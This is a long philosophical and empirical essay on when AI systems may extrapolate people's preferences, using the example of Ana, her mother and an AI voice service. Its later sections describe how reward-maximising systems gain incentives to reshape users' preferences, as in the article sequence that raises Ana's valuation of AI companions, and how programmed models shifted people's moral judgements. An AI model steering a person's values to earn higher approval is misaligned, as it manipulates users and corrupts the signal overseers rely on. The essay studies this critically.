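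*Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), a randomised trial by Peter Ditto and colleagues, tested whether discussion helps surrogates predict what a patient would want. It included 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate. Some surrogates read the patient's written instructions before making their predictions, and some also discussed the instructions with the patient. Neither made the predictions significantly more accurate. Among pairs where the patient had not written instructions before the trial, discussion did make people feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, which suggests that a family's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

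Surrogates make errors partly because they tend to predict what they would want for themselves, as Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001. Patients also change their minds, though in a 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, 17 of 24 studies found that more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time. Still, even a perfect record of what Ana's mother once said would sometimes be out of date. She would also have said it while healthy, about a condition she had never been in.

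In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want if they lost the ability to decide, and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would estimate what a patient with given characteristics would most likely want. Rid and Wendler meant this estimate to inform the family and doctors, who would still make the decision.

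William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that the most common preference predicted older patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. This is the medical version of the item mean, and it did well for the same reason, because a prediction that ignores the individual is usually right when most people want the same thing. But it is wrong for patients who want something unusual, and they most need somebody who knows them.

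Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would fine-tune a language model on material such as a patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and past treatment decisions to predict that patient's medical choices. They argued that this was technically feasible and ethically desirable, but they did not build such a model or test it on patients.

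The studies of digital twins give reasons for caution. A twin can use a person's records only if they are relevant to the question. Most people don't write about ventilators in their emails, though a long message about a relative's last weeks in intensive care might be very informative. Any test should therefore compare the personalised predictor's accuracy with that of guessing the most common preference, as well as with the family's. A predictor that only matched surrogates' 68% accuracy might have learned nothing about the individual patient.

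### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Suppose Ana's mother is 84, and most women of her age and religion refuse a ventilator. A predictor uses these facts to predict that she would refuse one too. The prediction is correct, but it isn't based on her own reason, which is that she watched her husband spend his last month on a ventilator, unable to speak.

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018) compares these predictors with a problem in law. Suppose most of the people at a concert got in without paying, and the organisers sue one attendee at random. That person probably did not pay, yet many people think a court should not hold them liable on that evidence alone, since it has nothing to do with what they did. Sharadin concludes that if relying on bare statistics is a serious problem in court, it should also worry us when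 predicting what a patient would want.

The comparison is limited because a court can decline to find anyone liable, whereas doctors must either start the ventilator or not. If doctors refuse to use statistics, they have to rely on a surrogate who is wrong about a third of the time. In *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* (2022), E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler considered the objection that a predictor relies on evidence the patient would not have used in deciding. They concluded that neither this objection nor the others based on autonomy give reason to reject predictors.

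However, a predictor that relies on the wrong reasons can give wrong answers later. Suppose the hospital has a new kind of ventilator that lets patients talk. If Ana's mother refused because of her husband's silence, she might accept this one. A predictor based on age and religion would still say she'd refuse. This is the same problem as with Ana's two utility functions.

Marchegiani poses a dilemma in which predictors are either unhelpful or unnecessary. One way to spell it out is to assume that a surrogate should decide based on the patient's own reasons. If Ana doesn't know what mattered to her mother, she can't tell whether the predictor's answer reflects it, so the answer doesn't help her decide on that basis. If she does know, she can work out the answer herself.

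This version of the dilemma leaves out the most common case, in which a surrogate knows a good deal about the patient but gets the answer wrong. Ana might know all about her father's last month and still say yes to the ventilator because she can't bear to lose her mother. A prediction of "no" could make her think again about what she already knows. Checking a proposed answer is also often easier than finding one. A personalised predictor might point to a letter in which her mother described that month, and Ana could read it and judge for herself. She would then be relying on the letter rather than on the model's explanation of its answer, which might be no more accurate than people's explanations of their own choices.

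A predictor could be useful even if it were no more accurate than families. Wendler and Rid found in a 2011 review that making treatment decisions for someone else distresses at least a third of surrogates, often for months and sometimes for years. Some might find a decision easier to live with if an independent prediction supported it.

Jakob Mainz raised a different objection in 2023 that better predictions would not answer. A patient may care about how others make the decision as well as which treatment they choose. Ana's mother might want Ana to decide, knowing that Ana could get it wrong, and might hate the idea of a machine reading her letters to work out whether she would want to live.

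## Under what conditions should a person's endorsement count?

Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that Ana would accept the voice service tonight, that she would regret it by spring, and that she would refuse if she first listened to a week of the calls. Which prediction the system should act on depends on when a person's endorsement makes an extrapolation right for them. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a question about well-being, asking which of a person's desires determine what is good for them.

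### Approval now, later or on reflection

The advantages of relying on Ana's present approval are that she can give it, other people can check that she gave it, and it leaves her in charge of her own life. But people often approve of things they misunderstand. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be unhappy. People also fail to want things that would be good for them. For example, someone who has no wish to taste pineapple might love it.

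People have better evidence for their approval after they have lived with the result. After a year with the service, Ana would know how her mother felt about the calls and whether she herself still visited. But this approval comes too late to guide the first decision, and the year may have changed her standards as well as her knowledge. She may get used to free evenings and be glad she accepted the service, or grow closer to her mother and be glad she refused it. She would then endorse either choice in hindsight, so her endorsement couldn't show which was better.

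The third candidate is Ana's idealised preference, which is what she would approve of under better conditions. Using it could provide the benefits of hindsight before the decision, but nobody can observe it, and it depends on how "better conditions" are defined.

### What a better-informed person would want

John Stuart Mill suggested in the 19th century that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Richard Brandt developed a more exact test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, with nobody pressing them towards an answer. If Ana dislikes all recorded voices only because a scam caller once frightened her, that dislike might fade as she thought about how the service works, while a dislike of the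 idea of a machine taking her place might remain.

In two papers from 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

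The change matters because the two versions of a person know different things. A fully informed Ana already knows how the calls sound, so she has no use for a trial week, but she might well want the actual Ana to have one. A system that copied what the informed Ana wants for herself would skip the trial.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to the much larger problem of what goal to give a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

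Extrapolating a volition means working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The third condition can exclude choices driven by motives people reject, not just choices based on factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition.

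Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less trustworthy:

- Spread is unpredictability. Ana's extrapolated view might depend on things nobody can predict, such as a conversation she has next month.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Ana might miss the visits if she accepted the service and resent the drive if she refused it.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

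The AI system would act where many people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many agree strongly and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm, consistent wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake.

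If spread and muddle grew too large, the system would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky intended the procedure only as a starting point. Its first task would be to find out what procedure people would prefer. He did not specify how to compute any of it, and he changed his mind about the role of the coherence rules while he was writing.

Yudkowsky was much more cautious about people helping one another. A friend should not extrapolate beyond what the other person would readily agree with, because we predict badly and like interfering in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent system would need different precautions, since granting a dangerous wish after a warning could amount to murder. But the rule for friends seems about right for an assistant that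 helps run Ana's affairs. The assistant could tell her that the service identifies itself as a machine and see whether that changes her mind, but it shouldn't act on a conclusion she has heard explained and rejected.

### Can one viewpoint take in every life?

Informed-preference accounts need someone who can compare the options properly. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that this approach is unworkable because nobody could know what every possible life would be like. Some of this knowledge comes only from experience, so the informed person would somehow have to live those lives.

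Suppose a person compares possible lives by living them one after another. Each life then affects how they experience the next. In Sobel's example, someone who has already lived through several first kisses can't find out what one would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. If the person instead forgets each life before starting the next, every first kiss really is a first, but they end up with many judgements made from different points of view, and it isn't clear how to combine them.

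Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. One example is the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity to them. Only a certain kind of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

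Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that both of her arguments apply to full information, and that an account could require less, such as everything the person is capable of knowing. The blogger Gwern's summary of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, similarly concludes that Sobel's argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake, and that most of the difficulties disappear without that requirement. The summary also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as we accept rough comparisons between flavours of ice cream.

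I find this reply convincing for Ana. She has to compare a few ways of looking after her mother, and she can learn a lot by listening to some calls and talking to a family that already uses the service. But her answer may then depend on which information she gets. Full information avoided this problem because nobody had to choose what to include.

### Choosing to become someone else

Suppose Ana's mother could move in with her. Ana has never cared for an ageing parent at home, so she can't know what it would be like. The experience might also change what she values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. Having a child is Paul's best-known example.

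Paul argues that we can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would value it, because we can't assign that value before the experience and our preferences may be different after it. She suggests that we can instead choose based on whether we want to discover what the new life, and our new self, would be like.

Richard Pettigrew replies that Ana can treat her own future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. She doesn't need to know what living with her mother would feel like if she can estimate how likely she is to value it at various levels. If other carers' experiences suggest a 60% chance that it would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5, compared with 0 for carrying on as now, its expected value is

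0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

This makes the choice possible, but the estimate is only as good as the evidence about Ana. The studies of digital twins found that what people in general think can be a poor guide to one person's response. Paul also objects to deciding such personal matters from statistics about other people, because this sets aside the person's own point of view.

Changing preferences need a further step. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future preferences and combining them. Suppose living with her mother is worth −2 by Ana's present preferences, because she values her independence, but would be worth 6 by the preferences she would have later. If her later preferences get weight w and her present ones get 1 − w, the total is

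−2(1 − w) + 6w = 8w − 2,

so she should invite her mother if w is more than 1/4.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this settles much, because it is hard to say what the weights should be. They add that a person is more than a series of momentary selves whose interests need balancing. An assistant that chose the weight w for Ana would in effect decide whether her mother moved in. It could help more by telling Ana how often other carers changed their minds and letting her decide how much that matters.

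### Why should the informed self have authority?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good for a person should want to correct those desires. Replacing a watch's weak battery makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might get wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, if Ana's desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be no independent fact for her to get wrong. If there is such a fact, then that fact matters, and her informed desires are only evidence of it.

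Sobel's 2009 paper answers that we can judge whether someone understands what the options are like without first deciding which one they ought to prefer. Someone testing which ice cream you like best might clean your palate between flavours and vary the order, so that you taste each one accurately. The tester can do this without knowing which flavour you ought to prefer. Similarly, if Ana wants the service because she imagines warm, lively conversations, but the calls are stilted, then in a sense she doesn't want the service as it really is.

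This is a good defence of giving people accurate information. It doesn't obviously extend to making them more dispassionate or more like the people they wish they were, since those changes do more than show them what an option is like. Enoch also exempted philosophers who are willing to revise our ordinary idea of value. He replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Rosati raises a different doubt about authority: a person may not care what their informed self wants. Norlin explains that a tactless person's informed self can't understand how the person's remarks hurt their friends without feeling empathy for those friends. If the tactless person has no empathy, they may not care about their informed self's wishes. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary version of them loves it.

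There are at least two ways to answer Rosati. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among their motives, so a tactless person who would like to be kinder has a reason of their own to listen to the adviser. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, that something can be good for you only if you are capable of caring about it. Sarch may be right about well-being, but this view is less useful to an assistant. If Ana couldn't care about a supposed benefit, it would be odd for the assistant to say it had extended her preferences by providing it.

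### Too many ways to improve a person

Even if some idealised version of Ana has authority, several such versions may disagree. Joe Carlsmith raised this objection in 2021, although the view that idealised attitudes determine value had been something like his own best guess. An artificial agent might have its goal written in one identifiable place, so that programmers could make the agent smarter and check that the goal stayed the same. People's values are mixed up with habits, beliefs and conflicting feelings, so a procedure that tidies them up also helps to determine what they are.

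Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and asks whether an altruist's idealised self should have read it. Those who have read it think it opened their eyes, while the altruist thinks it would be brainwashing. Full information seems to require reading the book, but the facts alone don't settle who is right. A person might also reach quite different values by learning the same things in a different order.

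Letting Ana choose the procedure herself raises further problems. She may have no consistent view about how she should reflect, and any view she does have could be wrong. We could rely on her idealised views instead, but we would need a procedure to find out what they were. It also isn't enough that she would approve of a procedure after going through it, because someone brainwashed into maximising the number of paperclips may be very grateful for the brainwashing.

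Still, different procedures could agree about a good deal. If Ana's possible idealised selves disagree about how many evenings a week the service should call, but all refuse to let it pretend to be her, the refusal doesn't depend on picking the right procedure. Carlsmith allows for such partial agreement and thinks some vagueness is tolerable. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may trust to different degrees. On this view, Ana's answer about the calls is partly a decision about who to be, so an assistant would be wrong to report it as a discovery.

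### Reflection that goes wrong

More reflection may also take people far from their original goals. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Knowledge has given the scientist different goals, not just better ways to pursue the hunter's.

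Stuart Armstrong fears that a process like coherent extrapolated volition could lead to a terrible outcome. In a 2013 thought experiment, he imagines his values changing in steps, where each version of him approves of the next but the first would be appalled by the last. He starts by wanting to be more altruistic and becoming so. The new Armstrong extends his concern from people to animals, and later versions extend it to all living things and then to objects, because each boundary looks arbitrary. The last version notices that living things destroy one another and valuable rocks, and concludes that he should end all life and preserve what remains.

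One remedy is to let the original person reject the result. Yudkowsky's measure of distance partly serves this purpose, since he would trust an extrapolation less as it became harder to explain. Armstrong thought that a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal was less exposed to the problem. But if the original person can reject any surprising conclusion, reflection can't correct their worst mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted the process to allow for moral growth, because many people once regarded slavery as normal and would have rejected the views that replaced theirs. A veto over irreversible actions only would prevent Armstrong's ending and still give people time to accept an unwelcome argument.

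Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values may fail under distribution shift, as a machine-learning model can, because they developed in a limited range of circumstances. Great power, a flood of new technology or very persuasive arguments could all take a person outside that range. So could idealisation, which means working out what a person would want if, for example, they had thought about a problem for a thousand years or knew every relevant fact. Nobody has ever been in either position, so a method that uses idealisation to extend preferences to new options would rely on human judgement in conditions where we have little evidence that it works well.

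Dai has also suggested a partial answer: idealise people in gentler ways, for example by simulating them in a safe, familiar place with good company and nobody trying to manipulate them. This avoids some of the strangeness, although a very long stay would still be new to them. Simpler steps would be enough for Ana. A month to think, a few sample calls and a conversation with her mother would improve her judgement without taking her far from the conditions in which it normally works.

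### Contentment with too little

Time and information may not be enough to make a person's endorsement count if they have learned to want less because their options are limited. Philosophers call such wants "adaptive preferences". In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen, who was more concerned with lasting deprivation, cited a survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were, if anything, in worse health.

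All three kinds of approval can miss this problem. The widows might have said at the time, and again a year later, that they were content. Better information would probably have helped some of them by showing them what good health was like. But a person can know all the facts about a better life and still believe it isn't meant for people like them.

Suppose Ana's mother says she doesn't mind being alone and that one call a week is plenty. She may like solitude, or she may have stopped wanting visits because she doesn't expect any or was brought up not to be a nuisance. A system that took her remark at face value could conclude that she doesn't need the service or her daughter.

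It would be just as bad to dismiss whatever poor or lonely people say they want. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), treats a preference as suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. Applying this standard requires some view of what a good life includes, so preferences alone aren't enough, but it does suggest a test. Ana could visit more often for a couple of months, without asking her mother to admit to anything, then see whether her mother still thought one call a week was plenty. If she did, Ana would have much better grounds for believing her.

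### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should not ultimately aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, whether present, later or idealised. People construct preferences from their values, social norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values, but that evidence can be misleading. On this view, Ana's mother's remark reflects both her values and how often people visit her, and the system has to separate the two.

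They propose that the system should instead follow standards suited to its role. Much of RLHF arguably works this way already. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they are usually saying how well it meets a standard, and not what they want for themselves. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such an assistant:

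- does not presume to know what a person wants, and avoids unjustified extrapolation from one context to another;
- accepts that some options may not be comparable, and helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best;
- respects the values behind a request, and lets them develop without manipulating or restricting them;
- respects the preferences and values of other people.

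Suppose the system predicts that Ana would tap "yes" to a version of the service that pretends to be her. A system that aims to satisfy her present preferences has a reason to sign her up. A good assistant would tell her what the service does and what it doesn't know about her wishes. Because of the last point on the list, it might also refuse to help deceive her mother, even if Ana had carefully considered and approved it. Ana's endorsement can authorise what the assistant does to her own life, but not everything it does to her mother's.

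This approach doesn't require finding one authoritative version of Ana, but some of the earlier difficulties remain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to support acceptable kinds of change in a person's values, such as exploration and reflection, but they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, a problem close to the question about Carlsmith's novel. The assistant also still has to learn what each user prefers, because a role standard can require it to be careful with a guess about the voice service but can't make the guess more accurate.

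### When people's extrapolations diverge

Ana, her brother and her mother could each reflect as well as anyone can and still disagree about the service. One response is to add up their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual argument for this, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences and the system's own preferences all satisfy the standard axioms for choices between gambles, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

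U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the unit for measuring each person's utility is arbitrary. Suppose that, compared with no service, the service is worth 3 to Ana, −1 to her brother and −1 to her mother. With equal weights the total is 1, so the system should sign up. If we measure the mother's utility in units a quarter of the size, her −1 becomes −4 and the total becomes −2, even though her preferences haven't changed. To choose between the two totals, we have to judge how much the mother's objection matters compared with Ana's wish, and we can't work that out from their preferences alone.

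Developers make similar judgements whenever they pool comparisons from many people in RLHF, often without noticing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every option a voter ranks below it. Suppose three voters rank a secret copy of a person's voice first, an honest copy second and no service last. Two others rank the honest copy first, no service second and the secret copy last. The honest copy wins with 7 points, against 6 for the secret copy and 2 for no service. Without the honest copy, the secret one beats no service by 3 points to 2. The result depends on which options the developer included, and the method doesn't consider who would be deceived.

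Coherent extrapolated volition would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, and would leave the rest open. When disagreement is deep, this is safer than adding up people's preferences as numbers, but the system may then do very little. The designers' rule for measuring agreement also has a large effect on what the system does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate the standards a system follows, aiming for ones that nobody affected could reasonably reject. This can give some people more say than others. In their example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. By the same reasoning, Ana's mother should probably have a veto over a machine that calls her in her daughter's voice. Her brother, who only dislikes the idea, has a weaker claim to one.

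People don't need to agree on choices that hardly affect anyone else. Ana and her brother can each have an assistant that follows their own taste in films. When a choice does affect others and they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying on standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. But to find those standards, a system has to predict how several people would reason about a situation none of them has faced, which is harder than predicting how Ana alone would. An actual agreement is much better evidence, and the family can get one by asking Ana's mother whether she wants the calls.

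## Can endorsement be tested when the system influences the person?

Ana's family can ask her mother directly, but a city or company that wants to follow the views of thousands of people can't ask all of them about every new proposal. So researchers have used language models to extend people's opinions to statements those people have never seen, and asked people to judge the results.

### Statements written on people's behalf

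In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tried to summarise American opinion on abortion in five statements, each representing a fifth of the population. They first surveyed 100 US residents, who answered open questions about abortion and rated how well five example statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate a new statement, and wrote statements that a group of similar people should all rate highly.

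The procedure adds one statement at a time. It looks for a statement that 20 people would rate highly, assigns it to the 20 with the highest predicted ratings, sets those people aside and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that, with perfect predictions and perfect writing, the final list would have a property they call balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 or more people who all rated their assigned statements below, say, 5 could find another statement that they would all rate 5 or higher.

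The predictions were fairly good. When the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings, GPT-4o's prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. It put 86.7% of pairs of unequal ratings in the right order, compared with 50% for a model that always gave the same prediction. The figure was 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so GPT-4o's accuracy did not come only from identifying popular statements. Digital twins did much worse in most new studies, probably because their records had less to do with the questions. In this study, each person had just written about abortion at length and rated four other statements on it.

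A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written in response to a single request. For each list, the researchers matched each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating.

| | Full procedure | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
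| People who felt it captured their view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People who felt it captured their view "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |

Of the 100 people, 84 gave their statement one of the top two ratings. But these people had not supplied the opinions that GPT-4o worked from, so they were not judging extrapolations of their own views. They were also matched to statements after rating them. If each person had only a 30% chance of giving any one statement a top-two rating, and the chances were independent, then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, would still be expected to give at least one of five statements such a rating. The result is good evidence that the list covered the range of opinion, but weak evidence that the model could predict what any particular person thought.

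Some later work does not collect people's ratings. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, produced lists of statements from drug reviews and from residents' suggestions for improving a city in Kentucky. They used GPT-4o to estimate how well each list represented the reviewers or residents, though they say that asking those people would be ideal. They also prove that if predicted ratings can be wrong by β levels, and the model's statements can fall δ levels short of the best possible, a large group may get statements up to 2β + δ levels worse than one they would all have preferred. No procedure can guarantee a smaller gap. Prediction errors of one level could therefore, on their own, leave a group with statements two levels worse.

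In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study systems that consult simulated people before answering a contentious question. They had no human ratings to compare with, so they tested whether a small set of simulations represented a larger pool. A small set could pass this test perfectly and still reproduce any bias that the whole pool shares, such as the digital twins' liking for algorithmic hiring.

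### Feeling represented

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people judged agents that spoke for them. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget between AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents, having an agent interview them and argue on their behalf, and giving an interview to a single AI system that then wrote the policy alone. They preferred having an agent to the single system, but most of them preferred taking part themselves to either. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

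Anthis and colleagues used budgets because simulated people in an earlier experiment had approved policies too easily. Those agents drafted policies in words, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because they already agreed. A budget forces a choice, since more money for one priority means less for another. Ana could also approve a statement too easily. She would surely endorse "Ana wants what is best for her mother", but we would learn nothing from that about her view of the voice service.

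Participants' views on policy also changed significantly during each process, and they changed more when people took part directly than when an agent spoke for them. Someone satisfied with the final budget may therefore be judging it by views they formed during the process.

Helping to build an agent can also make people trust it too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents that would represent them in home energy decisions. Participants corrected a description of themselves, then tested and refined their agent. Most came to feel that it represented them well, and some that it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when each person and their agent then separately answered questions about the same five scenarios, their agreement was mixed. The agents' answers were also more alike, more decisive and more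 abstract than the people's.

Fell calls participation a possible "overtrust engine" because it can increase trust while hiding errors. Twelve people are too few to show how often this happens. Most people also have no settled views about energy tariffs, so a mismatch may mean the person's answer was unstable, not that the agent was wrong. Still, the finding fits the earlier result that film viewers preferred corrected summaries of their tastes even though these predicted their choices no better.

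People can approve of a wrong extrapolation. A system can also win approval by changing a person's preferences until they match its extrapolation. If an assistant predicts that Ana will accept the voice service and then shows her cheerful stories about it for a month, she may well accept it and sincerely endorse the prediction.

### Whose values keep the score?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a reward function that depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

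Suppose an assistant shows Ana one article a day for two days. Article A gives advice on visiting an ageing parent, and article B praises AI companions for lonely people. At first she values A at 3 and B at 2. After seeing B once, she values B at 5 and still values A at 3.

| Articles shown | By her initial values | By her values at each moment | By her final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
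| A, then B | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| B, then A | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| B, then B | 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 10 |

The assistant should show A twice if the showings are judged by her initial values, but B twice if each is judged by her values at the time, because the first showing of B makes the second more valuable to her. Her final values favour B even more strongly. The assistant can change her values this way without intending to manipulate her, by choosing the sequence with the highest score.

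Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these ways of scoring. A recommender system that maximises total clicks over time uses the person's values at each moment, because people click on what they want at the time. RLHF is closer to using final values, because people usually judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. A developer who trains a reward model once and then optimises against it for a long time uses something like initial values.

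Planning further ahead can strengthen the incentive to influence people. Judged by Ana's values at each moment, A scores 3n over n days and B scores 2 + 5(n − 1). A is ahead by 1 after one day, but B is ahead by 1 after two days and by 57 after thirty. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will choose to influence the person if doing so leads to a higher average reward than any policy without that influence. Planning only a short way ahead causes other problems, because a system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait and lose the person's trust later.

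Using Ana's initial values would remove the incentive to show her B, but it would also prevent her from learning anything that changed her mind. It also would not remove every incentive to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

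The numbers can't show which kind of influence is acceptable. The table would be the same whether Article B was propaganda that played on Ana's guilt or corrected her false belief that the service hides that it is a machine.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system and find faults in all of them. The most cautious one requires the system's behaviour to score at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold. Which sequences pass for Ana depends on what "doing nothing" means. If she would otherwise read no articles, worth 0, all four sequences pass. If she would otherwise read A twice, any sequence containing B fails, because it scores 5 or less under her initial values, while reading A twice scores 6. In that case, the assistant could only show her what she would have read anyway.

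### How much AI systems change people's views

How much this matters in practice depends on how far AI systems can move people, and on whether the change lasts. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, programmed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions before judging them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. In half of the dilemmas, causing harm broke a moral rule but led to a better overall outcome, while in the other half, both rules and consequences counted against it. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma gives separate scores for rule-based and consequence-based thinking.

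| Model and score | Week before | With the model | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model, rule-based score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequence-based model, consequence-based score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These shifts are large compared with the standard deviation of people's initial scores, which was about 0.8 to 0.9. Practice alone can't explain the results, because the two models moved people in different directions. Two weeks later, people kept roughly 70% to 80% of the change, but they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

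The second study tested whether this influence spreads to other subjects. It had 274 participants, including a control group that used no model. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership, which the models had not been told to discuss. The rule-based model made people's thinking more rule-based, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that this shift reduced willingness to vote for each policy. They found no such effect for the consequence-based model. These estimates assume that nothing else explains the link between people's moral scores and their views of the policies, so they are less certain than the change in moral scores.

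An endorsement test that covers only the subject of a conversation could miss this kind of influence. An assistant that often talks to Ana about duty might change her view of the voice service without ever mentioning the service.

### Setting limits on change

If AI systems inevitably shape what people want, developers could try to govern how those wants change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that a system should improve a person's well-being only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

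| Constraint | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid setting a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid outcomes that the person will reject when looking back |
| Bounded influence | Keep changes in preferences below limits on size and speed |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing the factual errors behind a person's preferences |
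| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when it is less clear what the person wants |

The second constraint would not protect Ana by itself, because it uses her final values, and by those values showing her B two times scores highest in the table. The other constraints have to prevent the system from producing its own endorsement. Bounded influence does this by limiting how far Ana's expected preferences under the system can differ from those under a baseline, such as having no assistant or a human adviser. Seeing B once raises its value to her by 3, so a limit of 2 would rule out showing it even once, and a limit of 4 would allow one showing.

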